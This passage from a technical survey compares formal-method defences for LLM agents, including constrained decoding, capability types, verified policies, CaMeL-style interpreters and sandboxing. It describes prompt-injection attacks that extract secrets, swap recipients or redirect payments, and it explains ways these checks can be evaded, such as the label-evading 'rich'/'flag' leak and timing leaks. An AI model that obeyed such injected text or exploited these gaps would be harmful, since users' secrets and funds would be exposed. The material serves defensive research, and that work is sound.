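Even where form is all that matters, masking can change which valid text the model produces. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. The model considers 0 and 1 equally likely at every step, so each of the 17 valid strings should appear with probability 1/17, or about 6%. Under a mask, the model picks 0 first half the time, after which the mask permits only zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

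The mask accounts for whether a valid continuation exists, but not for how likely the model is to write one. The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would go on to complete a valid text. That chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The corrected weights are ½ · 1/16 and ½ · 1, a ratio of 1 to 16, so 00000 gets the correct probability of 1/17.

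For real grammars, nobody can compute this chance exactly. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar. Averaged over their tests, their estimate brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than plain masking did, on a standard distance measure, and took at most 25% longer. A method that resamples repeatedly was up to 20 times slower than masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent usually does better if it has trained with its shield.

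The distortion can matter for safety. Suppose a form accepts only "approve" or "reject", and the model would most often have written "I need more information". The mask removes that answer, so the model submits a valid decision that it would rarely have made without the mask.

### Types: checking code while the model writes it

Because of Rice's theorem, a checker that works before the program runs must reject some harmless programs or settle for a narrower property.

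One narrow property is that the program uses its data types correctly. Mündler and colleagues enforce this with constrained decoding in TypeScript, a widely used programming language. In one of their examples, a model has written

parseInt(num

where "num" is a number but the function parseInt requires a piece of text. A grammar would let the model finish with ", 10)", because that is correct syntax. The type checker masks it. It searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and lets the model continue with that. If TypeScript had no such operation, the checker would have masked "num" in the first place.

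The tests covered six open models and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, type checking removed 75% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, whereas perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9% and 5%. The share of new programs that worked correctly rose by only about 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

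Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling ".sort" on a number, which has no such operation. The model switched to ".toString()" and then kept adding operations until it ran out of time. Every step was valid, but the checker had led the model into code it couldn't finish.

What this method proves is that a finished program is well typed. A well-typed program can still delete the wrong folder.

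### Types that carry permissions

Types can express more if they also record which resources a piece of code may access. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in the programming language Scala 3. A capability is a value that a program must hold to use a resource, such as a file or a network connection. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of the program can reach. If a capability is unavailable at the point where an agent's code is inserted, no code written there can use it (*LACUNA*, 2026).

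In the TACIT system, a secret document arrives in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if that function holds no capabilities, and the result stays sealed. The agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects a function that writes the contract to a public file. If the agent prints a sealed value, the user sees the text and the agent sees only asterisks. A separate, trusted language model can summarise the document, and the summary is also sealed.

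Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model, most of which combined an ordinary task with an injected instruction to reveal secrets. With the secrets in sealed containers, none appeared in the agent's output in any trial. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%, but MiniMax withheld them in only 3 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them directly or posed as an administrator.

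The models completed about as many tasks in Scala as with ordinary tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% in Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher in Scala, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them.

The guarantee depends on the compiler, the roughly 1,000 lines of library code that connect the agent to the outside world, the software that runs the compiled code, and the trusted language model. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves in Lean, a proof-checking language, that a mathematical model of an extended version of this type system is sound. This supports the design but doesn't rule out a bug in the compiler. The guarantee also doesn't stop a program from leaking a secret bit by bit through how long it runs, and once the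 program launches an outside program, the types no longer constrain what happens.

### Proving the rule instead of the program

VeriGuard, the system of Miculicich and colleagues, uses full proofs. From a request in plain language, a language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, together with formal conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

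{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

which means that if the conditions *C*_pre hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*_post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the language model revises the function.

VeriGuard's proof covers only the function that checks the agent's actions. While the agent works, another language model reads its text and fills in the function's arguments, which may be wrong. In an example from VeriGuard's prompts, the text gives one email recipient's address but only the name of another, Dona, and the sample answer lists "dona@example.com". If that isn't Dona's address, the verified function will approve an email to the wrong address.

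On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. But none succeeded either when an ordinary language model judged each action, without any proof. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard had already reached 0% before the researchers added the verification step. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the proofs prevented attacks. The two defences differed in how many of the original tasks the agent still completed:

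| Agent's model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, language model as judge | Attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The share of tasks completed depended heavily on what happened after a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed no tasks when the first violation ended the whole task, 44.6% when only the offending tool call was blocked, and 63.3% when it was also told which rule it had broken.

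### Checking while the code runs

A program can check actual values during a run instead of having to account for every possible value. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does this with a special interpreter that executes the agent's code step by step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts values from it. The interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A policy function checks these labels before each tool call.

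Suppose the plan looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. A hidden instruction in the channel can't add steps to the plan, because the planning model never reads the channel, but it can still replace Bob's address with another one. Any address from the channel is labeled "untrusted", so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message, even if the address is correct.

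CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every leak, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives examples of leaks the labels miss. In one, a program starts with two variables, "rich" and "flag", both set to true. If the user's secret bank balance is high, the program sets "flag" to false. If "flag" is still true, it sets "rich" to false. With a high balance, this last step doesn't run, so "rich" stays true and the interpreter never labels it as secret. The program can then email a stranger whenever "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

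Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter they verified in Lean. Their main theorem concerns noninterference. For secrets, this means that two runs differing only in secret data look the same to an outsider. Because language models are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what the outsider can observe. It doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes. Their agent, RANDORI, first tries out its code in an artificial world, so that error messages from real, untrusted data can't influence the plan. The code may also endorse certain data, which means declaring in advance that it will trust them.

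The researchers compared the two systems on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with three runs of each. The attack column combines GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, except in the last row, which covers only MiMo-v2.5:

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
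| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | – | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped only a handful of further attacks. Most of the protection came from writing the plan before reading untrusted data. In about two thirds of task-attack combinations, the plan would never contain the calls the attack needs. These figures are rough, since 16 tasks leave margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, and they come from Garby and colleagues, who were testing a rival to their own system.

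Both successful attacks on RANDORI used the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent was still doing what the user asked when it paid. To stop it, a program would have to recognise that the bill was fraudulent, which again depends on what the text means.

### Moving some checks ahead of the run

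Checking a plan only while it runs can catch a violation late. Suppose a company's security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If its plan omits the approval, CaMeL's interpreter may run a long and costly analysis before it reaches the forbidden step. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It translates the plan's Python code into a finite-state model, much like the abstraction behind a shield, and a model checker tests every path through that model against temporal rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and repairs the plan.

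Because the whole plan is visible, the rules can include liveness properties, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on". A monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce such properties. In seven hand-made unsafe plans, CaMeLoT found every violation and a simplified version of CaMeL found one, though the researchers chose kinds of rules that CaMeL can't naturally express.

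CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that don't exist until the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. The model also allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject a plan whose loop would never violate a policy. The early checks had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On 97 tasks without attacks, agents completed 51 under CaMeLoT and 49 under CaMeL.

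### Permissions from the operating system

An operating system can confine a program written in any language by controlling which files it may open, which computers it may contact and which system calls (requests to the operating system) it may make. These controls require no knowledge of the code. They also cover outside programs that the code launches, which is why Odersky and colleagues recommend combining them with TACIT.

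Such permissions are coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a program may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send secrets in a normal-looking email. The operating system allows the connection and has no record of where the email's contents came from.

The confinement must also hold in practice. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, the environment model included the false assumption that the test environment was isolated. The environment was connected to the internet, and the AI models' actions reached real systems.

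### Rewriting the program

A rewriter adds the checks to the program before it runs. For example, if a script deletes a folder named in a settings file, the rewriter can replace the deletion with code that deletes the folder only if its path is inside the project folder, and otherwise stops.

One can then prove that a test precedes every deletion. A small, separate checker can confirm this by reading the new program, so nobody has to trust the rewriter. But the program must not be able to bypass the tests. If it can assemble new code as text and run it, it may add a deletion after the rewriter has finished. *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists similar features of Python among the reasons why strong guarantees are hard to give for that language. One of these features is reflection, which lets a program inspect and change itself while it runs. TACIT forbids reflection in the agent's code.

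The test and the deletion must also happen as one step. Otherwise another process could replace the folder with a link to a different one in between.

If the rules are the same, a rewritten program stops at the same operations as a monitored one, so the agent should complete about as many tasks with either method. Rewriting has the practical advantage that the new program runs on an ordinary interpreter and slows down only where the rewriter has inserted a test.

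### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, proving properties of a program took far too much work to be practical for a script that an agent writes and runs once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how much this has changed. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In work with the company Theorem, published in October 2026, the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

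An agent could submit each script with a proof that it obeys the rules, and a shield could run the script only if a small proof checker accepts the proof. Computer scientists have called this idea proof-carrying code since the 1990s. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this approach, because the shield refuses any script without a valid proof, including harmless ones.

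The proofs from October cover a narrow property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they address whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. They cover 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries, and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

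A script can exit normally after deleting the wrong folder. To rule out such deletions, someone has to specify formally which folders the agent may delete and how the file system behaves. Language models can help write these specifications, but a proof checker can't verify that the specifications match what the user wanted or how the real computer works.
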